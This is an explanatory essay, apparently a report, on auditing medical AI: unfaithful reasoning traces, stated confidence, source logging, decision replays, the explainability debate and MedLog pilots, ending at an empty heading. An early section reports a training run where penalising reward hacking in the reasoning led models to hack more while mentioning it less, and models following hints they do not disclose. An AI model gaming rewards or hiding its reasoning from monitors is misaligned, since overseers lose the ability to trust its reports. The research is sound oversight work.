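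Milder cues may have no effect. When Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of later questions.

The group also changed details in the cases themselves. Each model listed up to five reasons and quoted the words in the question that each reason was based on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and reran the question. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasons than it looks, because a careful doctor who listed four signs of a bleed would give the same diagnosis without any one of them.

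Across all the questions, deletions lowered accuracy slightly for every model, by one to five points. This weakens Afolabi and colleagues' further claim that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them. They compared how often deletions corrected a wrong answer with how often they spoiled a right one. GPT-5 had answered 92 questions correctly, so its correction rate depends on the other eight.

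Hints in real notes often look more like opinions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes six kinds of hint for general tests, including a professor's view, an answer the model supposedly gave earlier and an answer key hidden in the metadata. In a patient's record, a consultant's remark, an old discharge letter or a billing code could serve as similar hints. *Lie to Me* warns that its more explicit wording may increase both how many answers change and how many traces mention the hint, so percentages from different tests are not directly comparable.

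*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from non-medical questions that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. A referral letter that suggests concussion might draw the model's attention to the evidence for concussion, and the model might then base its answer on that evidence. For an investigator, a trace that left out the letter would still be incomplete, because without the letter the model might have weighed the same evidence differently.

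*Thought Branches* (2025) treats each answer as one sample from the many a model could give, and reruns the model from different points in its trace to see where a hint starts to shift the distribution of answers. The shift may come from a single bad step or build up through many small ones. An investigator could use a simpler test and run the woman's notes through the model 100 times with the referral letter and 100 times without it. If the model advises a scan in 60 runs with the letter and 95 without it, the letter affected the advice, even if the written reasons don't mention it. The comparison requires the full original prompt and the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time a case reaches court.

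### When training penalised the reasoning

Developers might hope to fix unfaithful traces by penalising bad reasoning wherever it appears in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high grade in training without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but does not work.

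*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs tracked the number of actual hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

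The run was small, had nothing to do with medicine and fed into no released product, but the mechanism should concern anyone who relies on a clean trace. Massachusetts General Hospital's commentary warns that a model's explanations may look appropriate in each case while its advice varies with insurance status or postcode across many patients. A developer who penalised any trace that mentioned insurance could end up with a model that still used insurance status but no longer mentioned it. Reading one patient's trace would not reveal this, but rerunning the case with a different insurance status might.

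### What a stated confidence is worth

A language model can also state how sure it is, but it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, and the number may not match the model's internal probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, compared stated confidence with internal probabilities on questions from which they had removed the right answer. LLaMA-3, a small model from 2024, stated an average confidence of 0.97, but its internal probability for the chosen option was 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. They could not make the comparison for GPT-5 because OpenAI's service did not supply the internal probabilities.

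On 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, GPT-5's average stated confidence was 0.81, close to its accuracy of 83%. Only 3.4% of its answers were both wrong and stated with a confidence above 0.8. When the researchers replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 0.69, and the share of confident errors rose to 18.6%.

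Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat every choice other than "insufficient information" as a failure to recognise missing information. But only the right answer had been removed from the list. The case description was as complete as before and may well have been enough to determine that answer, so "insufficient information" was not quite true. The test does show that GPT-5 usually picked a diagnosis when every one on offer was wrong, and that its stated confidence dropped too little for a reader to suspect a problem.

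The same group added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and criticised the models because their confidence hardly changed. For GPT-5, keeping nearly the same confidence seems reasonable, since the questions were the same and its accuracy did not fall.

Results were worse for photographs of skin. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with a panel of dermatologists. All three were overconfident relative to how often they agreed with the panel. Agreement rose with confidence, but on a subset of 318 cases the models gave nearly the same confidence rating whether the dermatologists had found the case easy or difficult. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many of the difficult ones, much as rechecking low-confidence scans in Würzburg left most of the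 missed bleeds undetected.

Newer models do not reliably solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is a general test of 15 models on 200 questions. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 0.98 confidence scores 0.96 and a right one scores almost 0, so lower is better. Two models beat the human tester, and more reasoning generally helped. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and some newer models did worse than older ones.

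Extra training can make a medical model's stated confidence more reliable, within limits. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) applied a calibration method to two small image-reading models, but their stated confidence still could not separate right from wrong answers on questions that required several clinical steps. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trained a model to label its diagnoses with low, medium or high confidence. Wrong diagnoses labelled high confidence made up 3.1% of all its outputs, compared with 17.4% under a simpler training method. Of the diagnoses it labelled high confidence, 82.2% were right. Together these figures imply that the model gave the "high" label to only about one output in six, so some of the improvement came from using the label sparingly.

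### Answers tied to logged sources

A hospital can control and record the documents a model works from, even if the model's own account of its reasons is unreliable. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a version of this for hospitals, but does not include a prototype.

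The proposed system would retrieve passages from a collection of guidelines, drug data and research papers. Each item would be labelled with its authors, date, version and a grade for the strength of its evidence. A dictionary of medical terms would resolve ambiguous abbreviations such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. A tamper-evident log would record the question, the passages retrieved, the answer and the steps in between. It would also record every change to the collection, so an auditor could recover its contents on a given day.

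Suppose a hospital's guideline for patients on blood thinners who fall changed in March from observation to scanning them all, but in April the system still advised observation. An auditor could check whether anyone had loaded the new version by then. If so, the auditor could use the log to see whether the search found it, or matched an abbreviation to the wrong term and found something else. The auditor could also open the cited passage and check that it supports the sentence it follows. These checks could trace the error to the document collection, the search or the written answer, which is rarely possible with an ordinary chatbot transcript.

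The log could not show that the cited passage decided the answer. Alu and Oluwadare want the model to reason only over the retrieved sources, but a prompt can't remove what the model learned in training. The model might advise observation because thousands of older texts did, and then attach the reference that fits best. The log would show the passage in the prompt and its number in the reply whether or not the passage had changed the answer. The logged "inference steps" help little, since any written reasoning among them may be as unfaithful as other traces.

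An auditor could test whether a cited passage influences the model's answer by running the question repeatedly with the passage removed, and then with its recommendation reversed. If the answer follows the reversed recommendation, the passage has influence. If the answer doesn't change in either test, the model may have ignored the passage or had enough support without it. The hint experiments suggest that influence may be a more common problem than ignored passages, because a model that follows a false hint three times out of four may also follow an outdated guideline.

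Alu and Oluwadare cite an evaluation of OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that answers doctors' questions with citations. Physicians rated its answers as clear, relevant and well supported, and some said that references to official guidelines made them more confident. Those ratings measure how the answers came across to physicians, and a reference added after an answer was written could reassure them in the same way.

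### Rating decisions instead of reasons

An auditor can also check whether each decision was safe given what anyone could have known at the time, without relying on the model's explanations. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for this called ClinTraj. It replays a patient's stay as a series of checkpoints, one at admission and one for each later day or stage with new results. At each checkpoint, the AI system receives the evidence available so far and its own earlier decisions, but not the treating doctors' thoughts or plans. It then recommends tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient.

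Raters score each decision for clinical validity, from unacceptable to acceptable, and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A decision that scores 2 or more for harm counts as potentially unsafe. The two scores are separate because a pointless test may be poor medicine without endangering anyone. A language model rated every decision. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then scored each decision in a sample of 300 complete replays, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The published rates are statistically adjusted to match these human ratings.

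The 300 cases came from a Chinese teaching hospital, an American hospital database called MIMIC-IV and a set of teaching cases called ASCENT. The last two columns cover only replays that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis.

| Source | Cases | Checkpoints per case | At least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval) | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital, cardiology | 96 | 4.8 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% |
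| MIMIC-IV, cardiology | 96 | 5.8 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% |
| ASCENT, several specialties | 108 | 2.7 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% |

A correct diagnosis at discharge is poor evidence that the earlier advice was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model from 2026, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese replays, but 35.2% of those replays included a potentially unsafe decision. The systems' most common failure in the Chinese cases was omitting urgent actions, at 42%, compared with 15% for settling on a diagnosis too early. The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose during the stay, from 23% at admission to 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge.

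The differences between the sources need careful interpretation because longer stays offer more chances for at least one bad decision, and the three percentages rise in the same order as the number of checkpoints. Data rules also barred GPT-5.6 Sol and another large model from the MIMIC-IV records, so those results come from smaller systems. The rates cover only AI systems, so they cannot show whether doctors would have done better. No patient received the advice, and a test that nobody ordered during the real stay could not return a result in the replay, even if the system requested it.

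Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to a bad decision. They took 150 first errors and continued each case from that point in several ways. When simply told to reconsider, the system fixed 24.8% of the errors by the next checkpoint. When given a correction that named the problem, the right action and the reason, it fixed 73.6%. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed within two checkpoints in 30.2% of cases after the detailed correction, compared with 19.7% after the simple instruction. One possible reason is that the system kept applying the correction after new results had made it outdated. An investigator therefore needs a log of what the doctor told the system and what it recommended afterwards, as well as a record that the doctor rejected the advice.

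ClinTraj avoids the question of whether written reasons are faithful, but it depends heavily on judgements of harm. The automated rater marked 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physician-based ratings. Raters were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but they also knew the final diagnosis, so hindsight may have affected their ratings. The human raters also agreed little with each other. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two medical experts in a lawsuit could review the same replay and disagree in good faith about when the decisions became dangerous.

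## Whether a validated system must also explain itself

The ClinTraj raters judged a system's decisions without relying on its reasons. A hospital could go further and do without reasons, provided the system had passed validation, meaning tests of how often it is right on patients it did not learn from. Doctors, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is acceptable. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question from six years and 25 journals. They found no consensus and no trend toward either side.

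### A duty to explain

Those who think patients are entitled to an explanation appeal first to consent and the chance to object. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a model that manages hospital admissions. Staff may know what the model is for and still be unable to tell one patient why another got the bed, so the patient can dispute only the result. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explanations whenever AI helps allocate scarce care.

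Doctors have a related problem because they answer for decisions that rest partly on the software. Suppose the doctor in the head CT example suspects a bleed and the screen shows "no bleed, 0.98". A colleague could tell her whether he had looked closely at the spot that worried her, but the tool can't. According to one publication in the review, the doctor may later say in court that the output seemed reasonable, the patient's lawyer may reply that the injury proves it was not, and the doctor would have no reasoning to point to.

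Blackman and Veerapen answer that consent has never required an explanation of how something works, only of its risks and benefits. They compare an unexplained AI diagnosis to an idiopathic illness, one with no known cause, for which patients already accept treatment. But a doctor who calls an illness idiopathic can list the tests that came back normal, and the patient can ask for another. They also call clinical guidelines black boxes, because about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. That seems wrong, since anyone can read a guideline and see which recommendation applied, even if that recommendation is untested. This isn't possible with the AI in dispute, although it has been tested.

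The public may care less about explanations than ethicists do. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries, which favoured accuracy over explanation more strongly in health care than in other fields. However, the witnesses in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney donor, while those in the other scenarios were people who use these systems at work, such as recruitment staff. Hearing from the patient may well have led jurors to put accuracy first.

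Blackman and Veerapen conclude that an unexplained system should not decide alone but may advise a doctor who weighs its output against everything else. This safeguard relies heavily on the doctor, and they cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use that evidence to question the value of explanations, but it also weakens the safeguard.

### Tested performance

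The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as the leading opponent of a duty to explain, argued in 2019 that careful testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain the results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed this theory was false. London adds that choosing a less accurate model for the sake of an explanation harms patients. If an explainable tool catches 88% of bleeds and an unexplainable one catches 90%, the explainable tool misses 20 more of every 1,000 bleeds.

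The two sides disagree about a well-known case in which a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia was less dangerous for people with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients aggressively in intensive care. Supporters of explanation say that anyone who saw this rule would catch the mistake. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that even a simple system with fuller data on treatment would have learned how dangerous asthma is without treatment. London is right, but the case also shows a limit of testing. Further tests on similar records would have confirmed the model, because asthma patients in those records did do better. Someone had to see the rule, or think hard about where the data came from, to recognize the danger of using the model to decide who needs intensive care.

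Explanations can also give false reassurance. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), argued that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. The tests in which heat maps persisted after a network was scrambled support this view. McCradden and Stedman, in *Explaining decisions without explainability* (2024), add that explanations may worsen decisions, and cite three experiments with wrong AI advice. As they describe them, only one, by Jacobs and colleagues, isolates the effect of the explanation. In that experiment, wrong advice did most harm when the software listed the patient's features that had supposedly led to it. The other two show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, which is a concern about the advice rather than the explanation.

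*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment with the opposite result to the Jabbour trial, where explanations did not help clinicians catch the model's errors. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with AI and a heat map than with AI alone, and were more likely to overrule the software when it was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide whether there is a lesion. A heat map can help in this way even if it is unfaithful to the model, so the result supports using heat maps to direct radiologists' attention, but not as evidence of why a model erred.

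McCradden and Stedman would instead ask whether the doctor's decision was reasonable. They imagine two patients for whom a tool predicts the same low risk of returning to hospital after discharge. One lives in the city and has good insurance, so a wrong prediction may mean a short trip back. The other lives in the country, is underinsured and tends not to seek care. A doctor can see that discharge is riskier for the second patient without knowing how the model works. McCradden and Stedman advise doctors to write down the reasons for their decisions. An investigator could learn from such a note how the doctor interpreted the output, but not why the output was wrong.

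### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) also rejects post hoc explanations, but she wants readable models instead of unexplained ones. If an explanation matched a model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where. Even when its predictions match the model's, it can misrepresent how the model reached them. Suppose an opaque model predicts kidney failure from blood results that worsen with age. A second model that uses only age might reproduce most of its predictions. Anyone using the second model to explain a patient's score would cite her age, which the original model never used.

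This argument applies to explanations that substitute a simpler model for the original. It does not apply to the experiments in which DeGrave's team swapped the side markers on an X-ray, because those tested the original model directly. Each result covered only one change to one film, but it showed exactly how that change affected the model's output.

One of the readable models Rudin describes is a score card that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Four of its five yes-or-no items add a point, and one subtracts a point.

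| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages come from the same sigmoid function that gave the head CT its score, with *z* equal to the total minus one. A computer chose the items and the points by searching for whole numbers that minimise

$$\text{average cross-entropy} + \lambda \times \text{number of items used}$$

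where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to drop an item. Doctors have long used score cards of this kind, usually without an algorithm to build them.

If a clerk ticked one item by mistake and the card shows 73.1%, an investigator can subtract the point and see that the risk should have been 50%. A five-item card also has fewer entries to get wrong than COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, which needs more than 130. If people mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5% of five-item cards.

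### What readability costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, and good evidence supports this for tabular data, where each column has a meaning such as age or blood pressure. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. When Rudin's group predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the group find errors in the data. These comparisons used data on rearrests and the electricity grid, so a hospital would need to repeat them on its own records.

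Images are harder, since no one can read a list of rules about pixels. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. According to Rudin, such networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. But the network learns how to measure similarity during training, so a doctor could see which earlier scan it matched to a patch without knowing whether the match was based on the tissue or on blur from the scanner. MedicalPatchNet, the patch-by-patch X-ray classifier, also missed slightly more positive cases than a standard network.

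In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour readable models where developers can build them, but doubt that this is always possible for images and text. Rudin's paper offers no readable substitute for a large language model that answers open questions about a patient.

Both sides also have general arguments. Blackman and Veerapen treat the matter as one of optimisation. If *F* is the set of all possible models, *R* the readable ones among them and *E* a model's error on future patients, then

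$$\min_{f \in R} E(f) \geq \min_{f \in F} E(f)$$

because the best readable model cannot beat the best model of any kind. The inequality is correct, but it allows the cost to be zero. It also compares models that nobody can be sure of finding. With limited data, a search among simpler models may well end in a better one, because they have less room to fit accidents of the training set.

Rudin argues that when data is limited, many different models perform almost equally well, and that a large set of such models (a "Rashomon set") probably includes a readable one. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, so a readable model is worth looking for but may not exist. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require companies that sell unreadable models to report how accurate readable ones are at the same task, so that the two could be compared for each tool. A stricter version would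 ban an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performed equally well.

### The comparison with drugs

Defenders of unexplained systems often compare them to drugs such as lithium and paracetamol, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how they work. Babic and colleagues argue that people trust such drugs because of the trials and institutions behind them.

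The comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to adopt a tool, except that a pill has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with the room it is used in. A paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review mentions an eye-disease model that had surpassed specialists during training but could not grade many photographs in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a fault of the model and its training data, and that doctors can discover it from open information about the model's development, without explanations of individual outputs.

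The comparison helps much less after an injury. Suppose a trial with 1,000 bleeds in each group finds that doctors miss 50 when working alone and 20 when using a tool, and that the woman in the example is one of the 20. The tool may have helped doctors find 30 bleeds they would have missed and misled them about none, in which case they would have missed hers anyway. Or it may have helped them find all 50 and misled them about 20 they would otherwise have found, in which case it caused them to miss hers. Both possibilities fit the trial result, so the trial shows that the tool is worth having but not whether it caused none of the 20 misses, all of them or some number in between.

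Drug trials have the same limit, which is hard to get around because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. With software, an investigator can do part of that experiment by rerunning the model on an altered scan and having a radiologist reread the original blind. The investigator still has to judge what the doctor on duty would have done without the output.

### The comparison with doctors

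Doctors also give reasons after the event, and these may not match what led to the decision. Hatherley and colleagues ask why critics hold software to a higher standard. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Healthcare and the Bioethics Challenges* gives a common answer, that clinicians are responsible for their decisions and can usually explain them coherently. But coherence is a weak test, because language models can easily produce coherent explanations too.

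Questioning a doctor is useful mainly because investigators can check the answers. If she says she examined the patient's pupils at two o'clock, they can compare this with the chart and the nurses' accounts. She may also mention something nobody recorded, such as a phone call during the examination. A language model can answer questions too, but unless someone gives it a record of what happened, it is only generating a plausible account.

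On the other hand, a doctor who has learned of the bleed can't return to what she knew before, while the same version of a model can process the same input again, so an investigator can test its stated reason directly. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about the effect on his own role. The stated reason may be a good one, but he would still refuse if the money were available. With a model, an investigator can change the fact that the explanation cites and see whether the output changes.

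Babic and colleagues think searching for such hidden motives is mostly a mistake. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. An American appeals court usually asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without investigating what moved the judge. Similarly, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney should hear how need, the chance of success and fairness justify his place.

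This works well for a kidney queue, where the dispute is about what is fair, but in the head CT case the dispute is about whether there was blood on the scan and why the tool did not report it. Babic and colleagues also allow an exception to their court comparison, which is that evidence the judge had taken a bribe would matter. A classifier that responds to the lettering on an X-ray is similar to a bribed judge, because some of its results will be right but nobody should rely on the next one. An appeals court also has a full trial record, which a hospital investigator may not have.

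### Choosing a tool, using it and answering for it

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different decisions in mind. London's case for testing is strongest when a hospital is choosing a tool, because the hospital most needs to know how often the tool is right on patients like its own. Rudin's proposals also apply at this stage, because a hospital can't make an unreadable model readable after buying it. Explanations are useful here too, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing and monitoring systems to find flaws and biases. But they are not enough for that purpose, since Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations failed to reveal shortcuts that users did not already suspect.

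The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises an article by Pierce and colleagues, who argue that accuracy is enough for everyday decisions and that the best reason to demand explanations is to improve care for future patients. But a doctor deciding whether to act on a single output can't tell from the tool's average accuracy when to overrule it. A list of the tool's known weaknesses, such as trouble detecting very faint bleeds, might help her more than a heat map.

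After an injury, the hospital has to account for what happened, and in the United Kingdom it also has a legal duty to be open with the patient. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* considers this duty especially difficult to reconcile with opaque systems. Blackman and Veerapen's review includes the argument that courts will need to know how and why the software produced its output, and the reply that expert witnesses will want the model's parameters, its training and validation records and perhaps their own audit, more than an automatically generated explanation. A validation certificate supplies none of these for the case in question. A readable model is not enough either, because an investigator cannot reconstruct even the result of a five-item score card if nobody kept the five answers.

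## Logging every prediction in four clinical deployments

A hospital can keep the five answers behind a score card, and much more, in an event log. Ordinary computer systems have long used a protocol called syslog to send short messages about logins, errors and restarts to a central log, which engineers read when something breaks. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalent for medicine called MedLog. Hospitals already log who opens a patient's chart, but those logs do not capture the use of AI models. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training and known limits, but they write them before the model is in use, so a card can't show what the model did on a particular night.

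*MedLog* (2026), a notice from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes the lab's MedLog project as an open protocol and reports four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam.

### The nine fields of a record

MedLog creates one record for each run of a model. The last column applies the fields to the invented head CT case.

| Field | What it holds | Head CT example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Times of the run and of data retrieval, server, record number | 02:14:07, server 2 |
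| Model instance | The exact model and version, with links to its documentation | Bleed detector, version 3.1 |
| User identity | The program or person that started the run | The program that forwards new scans |
| Target identity | The patient or insurance claim concerned | The woman's patient number |
| Inputs | The data, or a pointer to it if it is large | A pointer to the CT slices |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Heat maps, reasoning traces, retrieved passages, uncertainty estimates | *z* = 3.9 |
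| Outputs | What the software produced for people to see | "No bleed, 0.98" |
| Outcomes | Later treatment and results, where available | Discharge; bleed on the second scan |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments | None |

The software builds each record from a series of messages. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* defines five types, for the start of a run, an internal artifact, an output, an outcome and feedback. The start message contains everything known before the model answers, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. If an investigator found a start message for the woman's scan but no output message, the tool probably received the scan and never returned a result. The outcome arrives days later as a new message, which leaves the original entry unchanged.

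Each message has its own number and can carry a run number and the number of an earlier message it expands on. Suppose one program selects the CT slices, a second checks them for blood and a language model drafts the report. All three steps share a run number, so an investigator who finds an error in the report can follow the message numbers back to see whether the detector missed the bleed or the language model misreported a correct result.

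Two of the fields record less than their names suggest. MedLog requires only the identity of the program that called the model. It calls for identifying the people behind that program "when possible", which Noori and colleagues admit is harder on hospital wards, where teams share patients. The output field holds what the software prepared for display, which doesn't prove that anyone looked at it. A hospital can add traces from the chart's access log, which may show whether the doctor opened the result before she discharged the patient.

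### A falling score in intensive care

The most informative pilot took place at the University Hospital of Bern. There, a model called BEACON gives early warning of circulatory and respiratory failure, in a trial testing whether its alerts improve patients' outcomes. It recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes from bedside measurements and blood tests. Over 114 days, MedLog recorded every prediction for 212 admissions, producing 223,840 records. The average was about 1,056 records per admission, which at five-minute intervals covers 88 hours of care.

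One of BEACON's inputs is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Noori and colleagues took the 8,718 records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure, in 72 patients, and sorted them by the age of the last lactate test. The mean predicted risk was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, although both groups of records came from patients who were about to deteriorate.

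Doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, so patients in the training data who had been tested recently tended to be doing worse than those who had gone a long time without a test. The model partly learned to use the time since the last test as a measure of the doctors' concern. If a patient's score fell overnight only because nobody had taken blood, someone watching it could easily conclude that the treatment was working. The doctor might then decide from the low score that no test was needed, which would make the gap even longer.

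The analysis compares different groups of records, and patients with a fresh test may have been visibly sicker, so the age of the test may not account for the whole drop. The mean of 0.01 among patients who later had circulatory failure shows that the model gave almost no warning of those failures, but it does not prove poor calibration, because such failures may have been rare among all patients with old tests. The analysis may also have missed some failures, because BEACON's definition of circulatory failure includes a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, and a patient who deteriorated without a new test might not have met it.

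The developers had expected an effect of this kind and tested for it before deployment by resampling their test data to imitate regular measurements. They found only a minor effect. But they had labelled moments with missing lactate or blood pressure readings as "ambiguous" and left them out of both training and testing, which removed the situations in which the data were oldest.

The live records showed the effect because they used the patient's identity and time stamps to link the score from the outputs, the lactate value and its age from the inputs, and the later failure from the outcomes. A log of alarms alone would not have shown the problem, since a risk of 0.01 doesn't set off an alarm. The records also included post hoc importance scores for each input, but the comparison did not depend on them. Anyone investigating a single death in the unit could look up how old the lactate result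 was when the score fell, and then rerun the model with a newer result.

The team also used the log to check clinicians' complaint that alarms were frequent just after admission, and found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later went into organ failure as for those who stayed stable, so the alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. The team stopped sending doctors alarms from the first hour. An alarm in the log may therefore never have reached a doctor, and an investigator who did not know when the policy began could blame someone for ignoring an alarm that was never sent.

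Doctors tested lactate more often after an alarm. The chance of a test within four hours was 74% after a new circulatory alarm and 60% after randomly chosen moments in the same patients' stays. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% interval 1.29 to 2.62). Noori and colleagues caution that this does not show that the alarms caused the extra tests, because doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. The records come only from the trial arm in which doctors received alerts. If BEACON also calculated scores silently in the other arm, comparing the two arms could help show whether the alarms led to more testing.

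BEACON ranked women's risk of circulatory failure less accurately than men's, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.87. In one 18-day period the gap reached 0.311 and briefly crossed the team's warning threshold. The pilot included only 64 women, and Noori and colleagues attributed the spike to small numbers. A lawyer who wanted the model's accuracy for women in the fortnight of an injury would also have data on too few women to measure it reliably.

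### San Diego, Ho Chi Minh City and New York

The other three pilots had less to do with emergencies, and their size varied enormously.

| Place | What the model did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
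| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In San Diego, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, read patients' notes and answered each question seven times. The software used the majority answer, and the log kept all seven. Noori and colleagues measured agreement as the share of pairs of answers that matched. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so a five-to-two split gives 10 + 1 = 11 matching pairs, or 52%. Average agreement was 95.4%, but it was only 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. For 36.6% of patients, the seven answers were not all the same on whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital. If the log stored only the majority answer, a reviewer could not tell a four-to-three vote from a unanimous one. Even unanimous answers may be wrong, because seven samples from one model can all repeat the same mistake.

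The Vietnamese model predicted severe tetanus from the pulse waveform recorded by a wearable sensor. Its alerts increased as patients got worse but stayed frequent during recovery, probably because the training data contained few recovering patients. A doctor outside the treating team received the alerts and could comment on them. For one patient, the log contained five alerts that the doctor had dismissed or marked as uncertain, and the patient reached the most severe grade within six hours of each.

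However, the software created a record only when the predicted probability crossed 50%. The log would contain nothing about a patient who deteriorated while the model showed 40%, or about one whose waveform never reached the model. False alarms were therefore much easier to find in the pilot than missed deterioration, which is usually what a family wants explained.

The New York model, made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, had an AUC of only 0.646. It predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Those appointments made up just 0.07% of the records, so they would have barely affected any overall average. The team also used the time stamps to match predictions to an archive of severe weather, a comparison nobody had to anticipate when the log was set up. On days with heat waves, floods or storms, the no-show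 rate was about 5.5 percentage points higher, and the AUC fell by up to 0.084.

Stored inputs can also reveal a change in the equipment that produces a model's data. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, monitored the inputs of a model that predicts hospital admission. In mid-2023 its system detected a shift in the values of one blood test, which staff traced to a new testing kit introduced that March. The test contributed little to the score, so the effect was small in a simulation described by Noori and colleagues. After 18 months of uncorrected drift, the predicted risk had changed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

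Other proposals have been tested less on real patients. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar record on 1,000 invented patients, with a bias against one sex built into the data. The audit found a significant bias in a simple, readable model but not in a more complex one. A planted bias is easier to find than one like the lactate effect, which earlier tests had underestimated.

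### The Epic sepsis model

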